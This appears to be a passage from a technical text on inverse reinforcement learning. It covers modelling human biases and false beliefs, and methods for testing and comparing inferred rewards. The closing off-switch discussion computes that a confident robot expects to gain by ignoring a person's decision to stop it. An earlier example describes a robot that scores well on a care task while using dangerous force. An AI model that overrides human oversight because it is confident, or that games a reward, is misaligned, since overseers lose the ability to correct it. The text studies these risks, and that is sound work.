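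The walk wastes no time if the goal is to post a letter. If the goal is to buy tea and the person knows the opening hours, they now have to walk back past their home to the supermarket, so the journey takes 11 minutes instead of five. With a penalty of 1 per minute and β at 1, the six wasted minutes favour the letter by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. Even if this person buys tea nine times as often as they post letters, the observer will be 98 per cent sure that they are posting a letter.

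If the observer allows a 30 per cent chance that the person thinks the shop is open, the walk fits the goal of buying tea fairly well. The probability of that goal then rises from 2 per cent to 73 per cent.

Seeing the same mistake again would make the first observer even more confident, raising the evidence for the letter to about 160,000 to 1. For the second observer, another Sunday visit would count against the false belief, since the person has already found the shop closed once. The second observer would learn more by watching what the person does at the door, because someone who tries the handle and then heads for the supermarket probably wanted tea.

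The observer needs a basis for the 30 per cent figure, such as knowing that the person has just moved to the area. An observer who can assume any false belief without accounting for how unlikely it is can explain any walk, so beliefs need a prior just as goals do.

### False beliefs and temptation

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman model a person who may have biases and may plan using false beliefs. Their method works out how people with different preferences, beliefs and biases would act, then uses Bayes' rule to infer all three together from the person's actions.

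One of the biases is *time inconsistency*, in which a person's preferences change as a reward gets closer. Evans and colleagues model it with *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how impatient the person is. Under this model, a person's preference between two future rewards can reverse as both get closer, whereas the usual discount factor keeps their relative value the same.

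Suppose a healthy meal is worth 24 to someone and a doughnut is worth 10, with k at 1 per minute. The café is five minutes from home, and the route passes a doughnut shop after three minutes. Another branch of the doughnut shop is two minutes from home in the other direction.

| Where the person is | Meal at the café | Doughnut on the way | Doughnut at the other branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
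| Outside the doughnut shop | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.7 |

The person sets out for the café and ends up buying a doughnut. An observer who assumes consistent preferences can't easily explain this, because someone who wanted a doughnut all along would have gone to the nearer branch. A *naive* planner doesn't foresee the temptation, while a *sophisticated* one does and may avoid it. Suppose a back street reaches the café in six minutes without passing the doughnut shop. The sophisticated planner will take it, because the meal is still worth 3.4 by that route. The same observer would then conclude that this person likes the back street.

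Evans and colleagues also asked people to interpret the choices given to the model. Like the model, the participants explained some choices as systematic errors, and they seemed to allow for these errors when inferring preferences. As in the inverse planning experiments described earlier, this comparison measures the model's agreement with human observers, who can be wrong about why someone made a choice.

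In *Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan show that an irrational person can reveal more about their reward than a perfectly rational one, provided the observer models the irrationality correctly. In the example above, a patient person who walks to the café shows only that they value the meal more than a doughnut. For the impatient person, setting out for the café reveals that the meal is worth more than twice as much as a doughnut, and giving in at the door reveals that it is worth less than three times as much.

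But this precision depends on knowing k. An observer who thinks k is 0.5 will conclude that the meal is worth between 1.75 and 2 doughnuts, which excludes the true figure of 2.4. Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematically irrational person as merely noisy can be so misleading that the observer would do better to ignore the behaviour and keep their prior.

### A wrong picture of the controls

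People can also be wrong about what their actions do. Suppose a kitchen tap has its hot and cold sides reversed. A visitor who wants hot water turns the handle to the left and gets cold. An observer who assumes the visitor knows about the reversal will infer that they wanted cold water.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) estimates what a person expects each action to do, assuming that the person acts nearly optimally given those expectations. The observer first watches the person do tasks whose rewards are known, and finds the expected transition probabilities that make the person's actions most likely. The observer then keeps these probabilities fixed while inferring the person's goals in new tasks.

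Observing one task with a known goal isn't enough to infer what a person believes their actions do, because someone who believed that every action led straight to the goal might do anything. Observing several tasks with different goals rules out this explanation, since the same action can't lead straight to all of them. The observer can also narrow the possibilities by assuming that the person has only mixed up the available actions, such as turning left and turning right.

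In a simulated grid world, the standard maximum causal entropy method failed to learn the rewards of demonstrators with false expectations. It succeeded when Reddy and colleagues gave it estimates of those expectations. A method that tried to learn the rewards and expectations together did better than chance but much worse than their method.

The researchers then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players behaved as if gravity were weaker than it was, and often crashed. Using the method, the researchers found that a slower version of the game best explained the players' actions. They then used this version to help the players. Whenever a player pressed a key, the program worked out where the player expected the craft to go and chose the action most likely to take it there.

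| Average rating from 1 to 7 | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| I understood how to complete the task | 6.42 | 6.75 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |

With help, players had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes. They also went from 18 actions per minute to 84. Based on the first row of the table, most of the trouble seems to have been with the controls, since players understood the task from the start.

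This is good evidence that the help was useful, but weaker evidence that the method correctly identified what the players believed. The help slowed the craft by 30 per cent on average, which would probably make the game easier for anyone. And nobody can check the estimated beliefs directly, because the players' real beliefs are unknown.

### Plans that stop short

Many mistakes happen because people act before they have finished planning, as when someone leaves the house without their keys. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), Alanqary, Lin and colleagues studied such mistakes with a maze puzzle. The maze has three coloured gems, some behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one animation, a character who wants the red gem uses a key on the first of two doors without collecting the other keys, and gets stuck at the second.

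People watching the animation recognised the goal as soon as the first door opened. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability that the goal was the red gem fell at that moment. The model assumes that the planner has worked out the consequences of every action, and so would have known that opening the door put the red gem out of reach.

*Sequential Inverse Plan Search* (SIPS), which Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, assumes a planner who thinks a little way ahead, acts, and then thinks again. Each time the planner thinks, it can examine only a limited number of states. This limit is random, with an average of 38 in most of the tests. The chance of examining a state s next is

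P(s) ∝ exp(−(c(s) + h(s)) / T)

where c(s) is the cost of getting to s, h(s) is a rough guess at the remaining cost, and T sets how random the search is. When the planner reaches the limit, it heads for the last state it examined and plans again from there. If the rough guess ignores locked doors, the planner can walk into a dead end.

The observer uses this model to infer the goal as follows:

1. Create a set of hypotheses. Each has a goal drawn from the prior, an empty plan and a weight of 1.
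2. When the person acts, move every hypothesis forward by one step. If its plan covers this step, follow the plan. If not, run a short search to extend it.
3. Multiply each weight by the probability of the new observation under that hypothesis. A hypothesis that predicted a step east loses weight if the person steps north.
4. If a few hypotheses have nearly all the weight, copy those and drop most of the others. Then propose some changes, such as a goal near the person's current position or a new plan from the point where a prediction went wrong, and accept or reject each one according to how well it explains the observations.
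5. Add up the weights for each goal and divide by the total. This gives the posterior. Return to step 2 when the person acts again.

The fourth step lets the observer bring back a goal that seemed unlikely earlier. The method saves a lot of computation because it only extends plans that have run out, instead of working out the best action in every state.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the goals behind ten paths through the maze puzzle, six of which were inefficient or failed. The correlation between people's judgements and the model's inferences was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for a Boltzmann model. In four kinds of task, they also measured how often each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of a path.

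| Task | Possible goals | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL given the paths in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

Bayesian IRL did no better than guessing on two of the tasks, because its planning calculation hadn't finished after 250,000 iterations. When the researchers gave it the paths in advance, so it could concentrate on the relevant states, it ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS did on every task. So the table mainly shows that SIPS works where full planning takes too long. In the maze puzzle, SIPS averaged 0.86 seconds per step, compared with 154 seconds for Bayesian IRL.

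The inefficient paths in this test also came from the planning model that SIPS assumes. On paths from five real people, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent with the blocks. Its score with the blocks fell to 43 per cent when a simulated planner used a much cruder estimate of how far it was from the goal.

Alanqary and colleagues extended SIPS to include slips and confused goals, such as stacking "paer" when trying to spell "pear". How far someone gets before correcting a mistake can help to identify its type. Someone who turns back for their keys one step from the front door may have made a slip, but someone who turns back at the bus stop probably forgot to plan for them. In the maze experiment, 18 people judged 16 paths, and the extended model's correlation with their judgements was 0.87. Models that allowed only for slips did slightly better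 on paths that contained slips, but much worse on paths with bad plans.

People also plan further ahead in some situations than others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, modelled this by training several policies on one shared reward. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for everything after that. A separate network sets the weight given to each policy in each state. The table shows how often different models predicted people's next action in held-out test episodes from two simulated road tasks.

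| Model | Crossing a road (52 people) | Overtaking on a highway (47 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Limiting the planning depth improved predictions of people's actions, and letting it vary improved them further, but plain imitation still predicted actions best. The inferred rewards barely changed. Their correlation with the standard method's rewards was 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, close to the 0.80 to 0.88 between separate runs of the same method.

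### Learners and partial experts

A person who is new to a task may not yet know which actions suit them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several genres of film before finding that they like thrillers. An observer sees what the person chooses but not how much they enjoy it.

They prove that what the observer can learn depends on how the person learns. If the person's average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero, which is called *no-regret* learning, the observer can do well by assuming that the person's latest choice is the best one. But no method is guaranteed to find how much better that option is than the others, because someone who settles on thrillers may like comedies almost as much or may hate them.

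The observer can learn more if the person keeps making Boltzmann choices while their estimates of the options improve. The observer then only needs to find the rewards that match how often the person has chosen each option overall. Suppose someone tries tea, coffee and juice ten times each, then chooses tea 60 per cent of the time, coffee 30 per cent and juice 10 per cent. With β at 1, tea is really worth 0.69 more than coffee. The observer's estimate of this difference is 0.52 after 70 more drinks and 0.67 after 700, because the early experiments make up a shrinking share of the choices.

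Both results require the person to keep improving. Someone who tries coffee once, has a bad cup and never orders it again may never find out that they like it, in which case the observer won't find out either.

Sometimes no demonstrator is good at the whole task, but each is good at a different part. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that the observer knows an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible score. The observer rules out every reward function under which any person would have fallen short by more than their limit, and keeps the rest.

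They tested this on a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals that could act as shortcuts. Each simulated demonstrator knew about only one portal. The table shows how much reward the truly best policy would lose when scored with the inferred reward, so 0 is ideal.

| Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on each person's shortfall | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |

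Maximum entropy IRL hardly improved because it treats common behaviour as desirable, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignored any given portal. The researchers found a similar pattern when they trained a small language model on examples of arithmetic from five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five tools. With all five demonstrators, the reward their method learned ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75 per cent of the time. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32 per cent across different numbers of demonstrators, which is worse than choosing at random.

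The weakness of this approach is that the limit is hard to choose. If it is too strict, the observer will rule out the true reward, and if it is too generous, the demonstrations will rule out very little. The researchers suggest starting with a generous limit and tightening it while checking the results, but they acknowledge that a more principled method is still needed.

### Information missing from the recording

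In the closed shop example, the observer knew something that the person didn't. It is just as common for the person to know something that the observer doesn't, which can make sensible behaviour look like a mistake. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who give treatment A to the 25 per cent of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the data leave out blood pressure, the doctors seem to prefer B but choose wrongly a quarter of the time. A Boltzmann observer with β = 1 would conclude that B is worth 1.10 more than A for every patient.

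Their method estimates how much information might be missing. It first finds the single reward function that best explains all the recordings and keeps it fixed. It then adjusts that reward separately for each recording, penalizing large adjustments, to find roughly the smallest ones that would make the person's actions look nearly optimal.

In simulated navigation tasks, the size of the adjustments matched the amount of hidden information. The average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden fact determined one turn, 1.1 when one fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts determined two turns. In the first task, the method also raised the accuracy of predicted actions at the turn from 67.9 to 99.6 per cent.

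Benac and colleagues then applied it to records of how intensive care doctors treated low blood pressure.

| Information given to the method | Accuracy before adjustment | Accuracy after adjustment | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| All recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

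The accuracy after adjustment isn't very meaningful, because the method fits each adjustment to the actions it is meant to explain. The sizes of the adjustments are more informative. Adding unhelpful measurements made almost no difference to them, while adding useful ones reduced them by more than half. The remaining 5.63 could reflect things the doctors saw at the bedside, but only if they were treating their patients nearly optimally. The method assumes they were, so it can't distinguish missing information from bad decisions.

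### Can the observer learn the biases from data?

Most of these remedies require someone to decide in advance what kind of mistake the person makes. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah, Noah Gundotra and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a neural network to plan the way the demonstrator does, including any biases. They then searched for the reward function that would lead this network to produce the observed behaviour.

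An observer can't separate a person's biases from their reward using behaviour alone, as a later section explains, so the method needed a further assumption. One version assumed that the observer knew the true rewards for some of the tasks. The other assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, so the network first learned to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted to the demonstrations.

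They tested both versions on simulated demonstrators with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. Learning the bias could produce better inferred rewards than assuming the wrong one, but this gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network that only approximates one. A better network might make the gain outweigh the loss, but the researchers concluded that, for the foreseeable future, observers would need to combine data with existing knowledge of human biases.

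### Which modelling errors are harmless?

An observer who assumes the wrong β can still rank all policies correctly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also proves theorems about other modelling errors, assuming the observer has unlimited data. It distinguishes between inferring a reward that ranks every policy correctly and one that only identifies the best policies.

| What the observer assumes | What is true instead | What the inferred reward gets right |
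|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann choices | Boltzmann choices with a different β | The ranking of all policies |
| Boltzmann choices | The person takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes | The best policies |
| Maximum causal entropy | The same model with a different amount of randomness | The ranking of all policies |
| Perfect optimality | Anything else | No guarantee |
| Any of these models | A different discount factor or different transition probabilities | No guarantee |

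The result in the second row is the most reassuring. The Boltzmann observer will still find the best policies when a person makes mistakes in almost any pattern, as long as the best action in each state is also the person's most common one. The person who walks to the closed shop breaks this condition because their most likely action is the wrong one.

The last row is surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily. The problem arises because potential shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour only if its formula uses the person's own discount factor. If that factor is 0.9 but the observer assumes 0.95, the observer will treat adding 0.95Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward as harmless. With the true discount factor, this change leaves an extra reward of 0.05Φ(s′). If the potential of standing at the window is 1,000, the extra reward for arriving there is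 50, compared with 1 for a full kettle. The original and changed reward functions fit the recordings equally well, but anyone who plans with the changed one and the correct discount factor will head for the window.

These theorems cover only whether the inferred reward gets the best policies or the ranking exactly right, so they don't show how bad the errors are. The 2023 paper says that a nearly correct discount factor should give a nearly correct result. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) instead measured the distance between the true and inferred rewards, and concluded that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

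Large errors are possible partly because the observer allows so many reward functions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that the wrong discount factor can be harmless if the observer considers only reward functions that reward a single transition. It is also harmless if the observer considers only single goal states in a kitchen where every action succeeds, because the shortest route is best whatever the discount factor. A short list of such goals therefore protects the observer from this error. It doesn't help when the person is wrong about the world, since someone who wrongly believes that a shop is open plans with different transition probabilities from the observer's.

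## Testing an inferred goal before acting on it

An observer with real recordings rarely knows which modelling errors they have made, but they can still test the inferred reward before a robot acts on it. The easiest test requires only the recordings they already have.

### Predicting withheld demonstrations

The observer sets some demonstrations aside, fits the reward to the rest, and calculates how probable the withheld ones are under the fitted reward. Withholding whole demonstrations is best, because a single missing step is easy to guess from the steps around it.

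If the trips used for fitting are much more probable under the model than the withheld ones, the reward has too many adjustable numbers for the data. If both are improbable, then probably either the behavioural model is wrong or the list of goals or features is incomplete. For example, a model with no feature for wet floor will keep predicting the short route while people walk around the puddle.

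A reward can pass this test and still be wrong, because the withheld trips usually come from the same room as the trips used to infer it. In the coffee example, the weights that implied the person enjoys walking would predict withheld trips from the first room as well as any other weights could. A model can also predict well without inferring a reward, as plain imitation did in the road-crossing study.

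Withholding a whole layout makes the test harder to pass. In the second room, where going around the laptop took six extra steps, the same weights predicted that the person would go around it 99.7 per cent of the time, but the person did so only half the time.

The overall score can also be good even if the program never learned one of the features. In simulation, Merker and colleagues scored each inferred reward by averaging the true reward of the 20 withheld paths it ranked highest. When the demonstrators had ignored the mug's height above the table, the score was high from the start, probably because paths that did well on the other three features also did well on height.

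### Planning in a changed room

The next check is to change the room, plan with the inferred reward, and ask the person whether they would want a robot to follow the resulting plan. The observer can do most of this in simulation, which is safer.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a wrong reward can pass this test too. Suppose the person would rather fill the kettle than a jug, and a jug than a flower vase, but the observer has ranked the kettle first, the vase second and the jug third. The mistake has no effect until the kettle breaks and the robot fills the vase instead of the jug. Some of the changes should therefore take away the person's first choice. In one maze experiment in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the method for choosing informative environments often picked mazes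 in which the simulated expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert then moved at random, which revealed that the squares it could reach were equally rewarding.

If the plan is bad, the planning program may be at fault rather than the inferred reward. To check, the observer can record the person doing the task in the changed room and score that path with the inferred reward. If the person's path scores higher than the robot's plan, the program has missed a better plan.

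The observer should also train a new policy on the learned reward, because a policy trained alongside the reward can perform well even when the reward is faulty. When Gleave and colleagues tried adversarial IRL in a maze, the policy trained alongside the reward scored −5.4, close to the −5.2 of policies trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the learned reward averaged −27.3.

An inferred goal that works in one changed room may still fail in the next. *Inferring Transferable Rewards* took what several methods had learned from 100 demonstrations and tested it in 1,000 new environments. In the worst of these, a reward learned in a single environment lost 0.24 compared with the best possible behaviour, more than the 0.20 lost by behaviour cloning. A reward learned from carefully chosen environments lost 0.13. More demonstrations in the same environments wouldn't remove all of this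 loss.

The person's judgement also depends on what they can see. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studied rewards that language models had written, not inferred from behaviour, but the problem of judging the results is the same. Two of the researchers watched videos of simulated robots and rated whether each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 for simple arm movements, but only at 0.36 for care tasks and 0.26 for humanoid robots. One robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. Force is hard to see in a video, so it makes sense to also show the judge measurements of force and speed.

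It also helps to ask separately whether the robot finished the task and whether it did it acceptably. Nine of 67 humanoid policies received more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, but the raters found all nine unnatural. The two raters agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83), so one person may approve of how a robot does a task when others in the household don't.

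### Comparing rewards when the truth is known

The observer can test the inference method in simulation by choosing a reward, generating demonstrations from it, running the whole inference on them and comparing the result with the chosen reward. A method that fails this test is unlikely to recover a real person's reward, though passing it doesn't show what any particular person wants.

Comparing two rewards by subtracting one table of numbers from the other can mislead, because tables that lead to the same behaviour can differ more than tables that describe opposite goals. In the earlier example of walking from the door (A) to the tap (B) to a full kettle (C), the original table gives a reward of 1 for moving from B to C and 0 for every other move. Potential shaping produced a second table that leads to the same behaviour. A third table, with −1 for moving from B to C, describes someone who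 wants the kettle left empty. There are nine possible moves among the three places, including staying put. If we measure distance as the square root of the summed squared differences over these moves, the original is 9.5 away from its shaped version and only 2 away from its opposite.

Scale causes a similar problem. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) notes that multiplying a reward function by a large positive number can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. Two reward functions with tiny values can be almost identical and still rank policies in opposite orders.

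Gleave and colleagues' *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison*, or EPIC, removes the effects of shaping and scale:

1. For each move from s to s′, take the reward, subtract the average reward for leaving s, and add γ times the average reward for leaving s′. Then subtract γ times the average reward over all moves.
2. Choose which moves to compare and how much weight to give each one. This choice is called the *coverage distribution*. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over these moves.
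3. Convert the correlation into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The result is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

The first step works because a potential at s lowers every reward for leaving s by the same amount. It lowers the average by that amount too, so subtracting the average cancels it. Adding the average for s′ cancels the potential there in the same way. With γ at 0.9 and equal weight on all nine moves, the two kettle tables become identical:

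| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Either reward after step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 4.5 | 0.20 |
| B to C | 1 | −4 | 0.57 |
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Stay at B | 0 | −0.5 | −0.13 |

The EPIC distance is therefore 0 between the original and its shaped version, and 1 between the original and its opposite.

EPIC can also reveal differences that a trial run misses. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards on a small grid with a cliff. Both led to the same path when every step succeeded, but the EPIC distance between them was 0.27, and their best paths differed when the walker might slip. They also prove that a small distance limits how much reward a robot can lose by planning with one reward when the other is true. This limit holds even in a new environment, provided the coverage distribution includes the moves that the best plans would make.

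To show why that condition matters, they built a "mirage" reward, which matched the true reward except for a larger reward at one out-of-the-way spot. The table compares the mirage reward with two learned rewards in the maze where policies trained on the true reward scored −5.2.

| Reward | Distance from truth, random moves | Distance from truth, random and expert moves | Score of new policies |
|---|---|---|---|
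| Learned from comparisons of paths | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial IRL, state only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

Random movement rarely reached the misleading spot, so the mirage seemed the best of the three. Combining random moves with an expert's moves revealed its flaw.

EPIC does not use transition probabilities, so an observer can apply it without knowing how the next kitchen will work, but it may give weight to impossible transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where they can be inaccurate. EPIC also treats two rewards as different when they give an action the same average reward but divide it differently among the action's outcomes. In the earlier tap example, someone who wanted a full kettle and someone who wanted to be splashed had the same reasons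 to run the tap, but EPIC would count their rewards as different.

STARC (*Standardised Reward Comparison*) metrics use the transition probabilities. One version works as follows:

1. Choose any fixed policy, such as moving at random, and calculate the value V of each state under it. Replace the reward for each action with E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s), averaging over the action's possible outcomes. The result is how much better the action is than following the fixed policy.
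2. Divide each table by its overall size, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Subtract one table from the other and measure the size of the difference.

After the first two steps, subtracting one reward from the other no longer gives a misleading result. Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also prove that a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, measured as a share of the reward at stake. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, this version of STARC had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

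In larger environments, the observer has to estimate the distance from samples, and noise can inflate the estimate. In a simulated arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and its shaped version was 0.90 instead of 0. The estimated distance to the opposite reward was 1.71, so the estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, but their values were unreliable.

A STARC distance also applies only to the environment it was calculated for. The distance between the full-kettle and splash rewards is 0 with the old tap, but not with a new tap that never splashes. The observer should therefore calculate the distance using the transition probabilities of the kitchen where the robot will work.

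Outside simulation, there is usually no true reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting a result more if several methods agree. This helps only if the methods make different assumptions. For example, if they all assume the Sunday walker knows the opening hours, they will agree that the walker wanted to post a letter, even if that assumption is wrong.

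### How badly could the plan do?

For a real person, the observer can use Bayesian IRL to sample rewards that fit the demonstrations and see how a proposed plan does under each. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a bound on how much the plan might lose:

1. Draw many rewards from the posterior, for example 1,000.
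2. For each reward, calculate the value of the best possible plan and subtract the value of the proposed plan. The difference is the loss if that reward is the true one.
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Read off a high one. The 950th estimates the loss that the plan has a 95 per cent chance of staying below. To be 95 per cent confident of not underestimating that figure, take the 961st.

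Doubling a reward also doubles the loss, so Brown and Niekum require the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1.

The coffee example is a small version of this calculation, with β = 1 setting the scale instead. Four pairs of weights fitted the first room equally well. In the second room, going around the laptop loses nothing under three of them and 1.8 under the fourth. Crossing loses 5.7 under one pair and 2.2 under another. A robot that had seen only the first room should therefore go around, even though it can't tell which pair is right.

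Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 simulated grids. The bound averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine. The true loss stayed within the bound about 98 per cent of the time. An older theoretical bound needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

They also used one demonstration of safe driving to compare three policies. The table includes a simpler bound, which is based only on how far each policy's feature counts are from the demonstrator's and is calculated for the worst possible weights.

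| Driving policy | Collisions | Bound from sampled rewards | Bound from feature counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars and prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road but ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The feature-count bound ranked the safest driver last because that driver preferred the right lane, which counted as a large departure from the demonstrator's random lane changes. The sampled rewards reflected the demonstrator's choices in traffic and ranked the policies correctly.

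The bound's reliability depends on how accurate the posterior is. When the demonstrators acted at random 20 per cent of the time, setting β between about 1 and 10 gave reliable bounds. With β at 50, the program treated slips as deliberate choices, and the true loss often exceeded the bound. The bound also doesn't account for goals that none of the sampled rewards represent.

### Acting while the reward is uncertain

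A robot that plans with the average of its sampled rewards ignores how much those rewards differ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the danger with a designer who writes a reward for crossing dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer never thinks of lava and includes no deliberate penalty for it, so the robot may drive straight into lava when it later encounters it.

Their method, inverse reward design, assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind:

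P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned in that environment by a robot following the written reward)

That environment had no lava, so the written reward is equally probable whether the designer would hate lava, like it, or be indifferent to it. The posterior for lava's weight is therefore the same as the prior.

Suppose the possible reward weights for crossing a square of lava are −10, 0 and +10, all equally likely. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and crossing the lava saves four steps. The average weight is 0, so a robot that plans with the average crosses the lava. A cautious robot scores each route by its worst sampled weight. Crossing could subtract 10, while the extra steps of the detour subtract only 4, so this robot goes around.

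Worst-case planning needs a reference point because adding the same constant to a feature on every path can change which path has the best worst case, even though it never changes which path is best under a single reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared each path's reward with a reference reward. In their tests, the best reference was the average feature counts from the design environment, which makes the robot fall back on behaviour similar to what the designer would have seen there.

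"Inverse Reward Design" infers the true objective from a written reward instead of demonstrations, but much of its method also works with demonstrations. One of its approximations treats the written reward as if it had produced β demonstrations, then applies maximum entropy IRL to them. With real demonstrations, the recorded environment replaces the design environment, and any feature absent from it keeps its prior weight. The same reasoning applies to features that always occurred together. If every recording ended with a full kettle beside a red chair, a cautious robot will aim for a full kettle beside a red chair. The paper's model of the designer's mistakes doesn't apply to demonstrations, because forgetting lava when writing a reward is a different kind of mistake from walking to a closed shop.

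In harder tests, the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no ready-made lava detector, but caution still helped it avoid lava. It did less well when a classifier had first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because some of the lava then looked familiar.

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. In a new kitchen, it might refuse to cross an unfamiliar floor. Brown and Niekum's percentile is less strict than the worst case, because a plan isn't rejected for scoring badly under just one of 1,000 sampled rewards. The robot should be stricter when a mistake would do more harm. An 88 per cent chance that someone wants the kettle is enough to justify fetching a mug, but not pouring boiling water near their hands. When caution would rule out something useful, the robot can ask the person.

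### Matching symptoms to remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the recordings well but predicts withheld trips poorly | Too many adjustable weights | Use fewer features or collect more recordings |
| Predicts withheld trips well but plans badly in a new room | Several rewards fit the old room | Record the person in a room where those rewards lead to different actions |
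| The original policy works but a newly trained one fails | The reward is accurate only near familiar paths | Collect more varied demonstrations and retrain from scratch |
| The plan scores well but the person dislikes how the robot does the task | A feature is missing | Ask what is wrong and add a feature for it |
| The reward distance is small but the plan is bad | The comparison missed important states | Include both random and expert moves |
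| Losses often exceed the bound | The model trusts the demonstrator too much | Lower β or model the person's mistakes |
| The robot avoids harmless new things | The demonstrations never tested those features | Ask about them or record a demonstration that includes them |

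## How far task goals stand in for human values

A goal that passes these tests may be all a robot needs to fetch the right mug. Some researchers hope that machines could also learn what people value by applying the same kind of inference to much more behaviour. The best known of them is Stuart Russell, who first posed the IRL problem. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2017), he called human behaviour the best source of information about human values.

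### The case for learning values from behaviour

Russell gives a fuller argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, using the term "preferences" instead of "values". People can rarely specify their objectives completely and correctly, and a capable machine with a fixed objective is likely to resist interference. Russell therefore wants machines to pursue human preferences, to start out uncertain about them, and to keep learning about them from what people do.

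Records of human behaviour are abundant. Steinhardt and Evans, machine-learning researchers who are critics of the idea of inferring values from behaviour, point out that Facebook's logs alone provide trillions of data points, and that videos, history books and literature also record behaviour. People produce this evidence without extra effort, and it can reveal wants they would struggle to put into words.

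Uncertainty about what a person wants also gives a robot a reason to leave that person in charge. Suppose a robot is 60 per cent sure that someone wants the sink emptied. Emptying it is worth 10 if the robot is right and −10 if it is wrong, so going ahead is worth 2 on average. If the robot first lets the person stop it, and the person always decides correctly, the average rises to 6. Russell cites a general result that a robot uncertain about a person's preferences has no incentive to stop the person from switching it off.

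This protection weakens as the robot becomes more confident. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision one time in 20. At 60 per cent confidence, letting the person decide is worth 5.5, compared with 2 for going ahead. At 98 per cent, letting the person decide is worth 9.3, compared with 9.6 for going ahead, so the robot expects to do better by ignoring the person.

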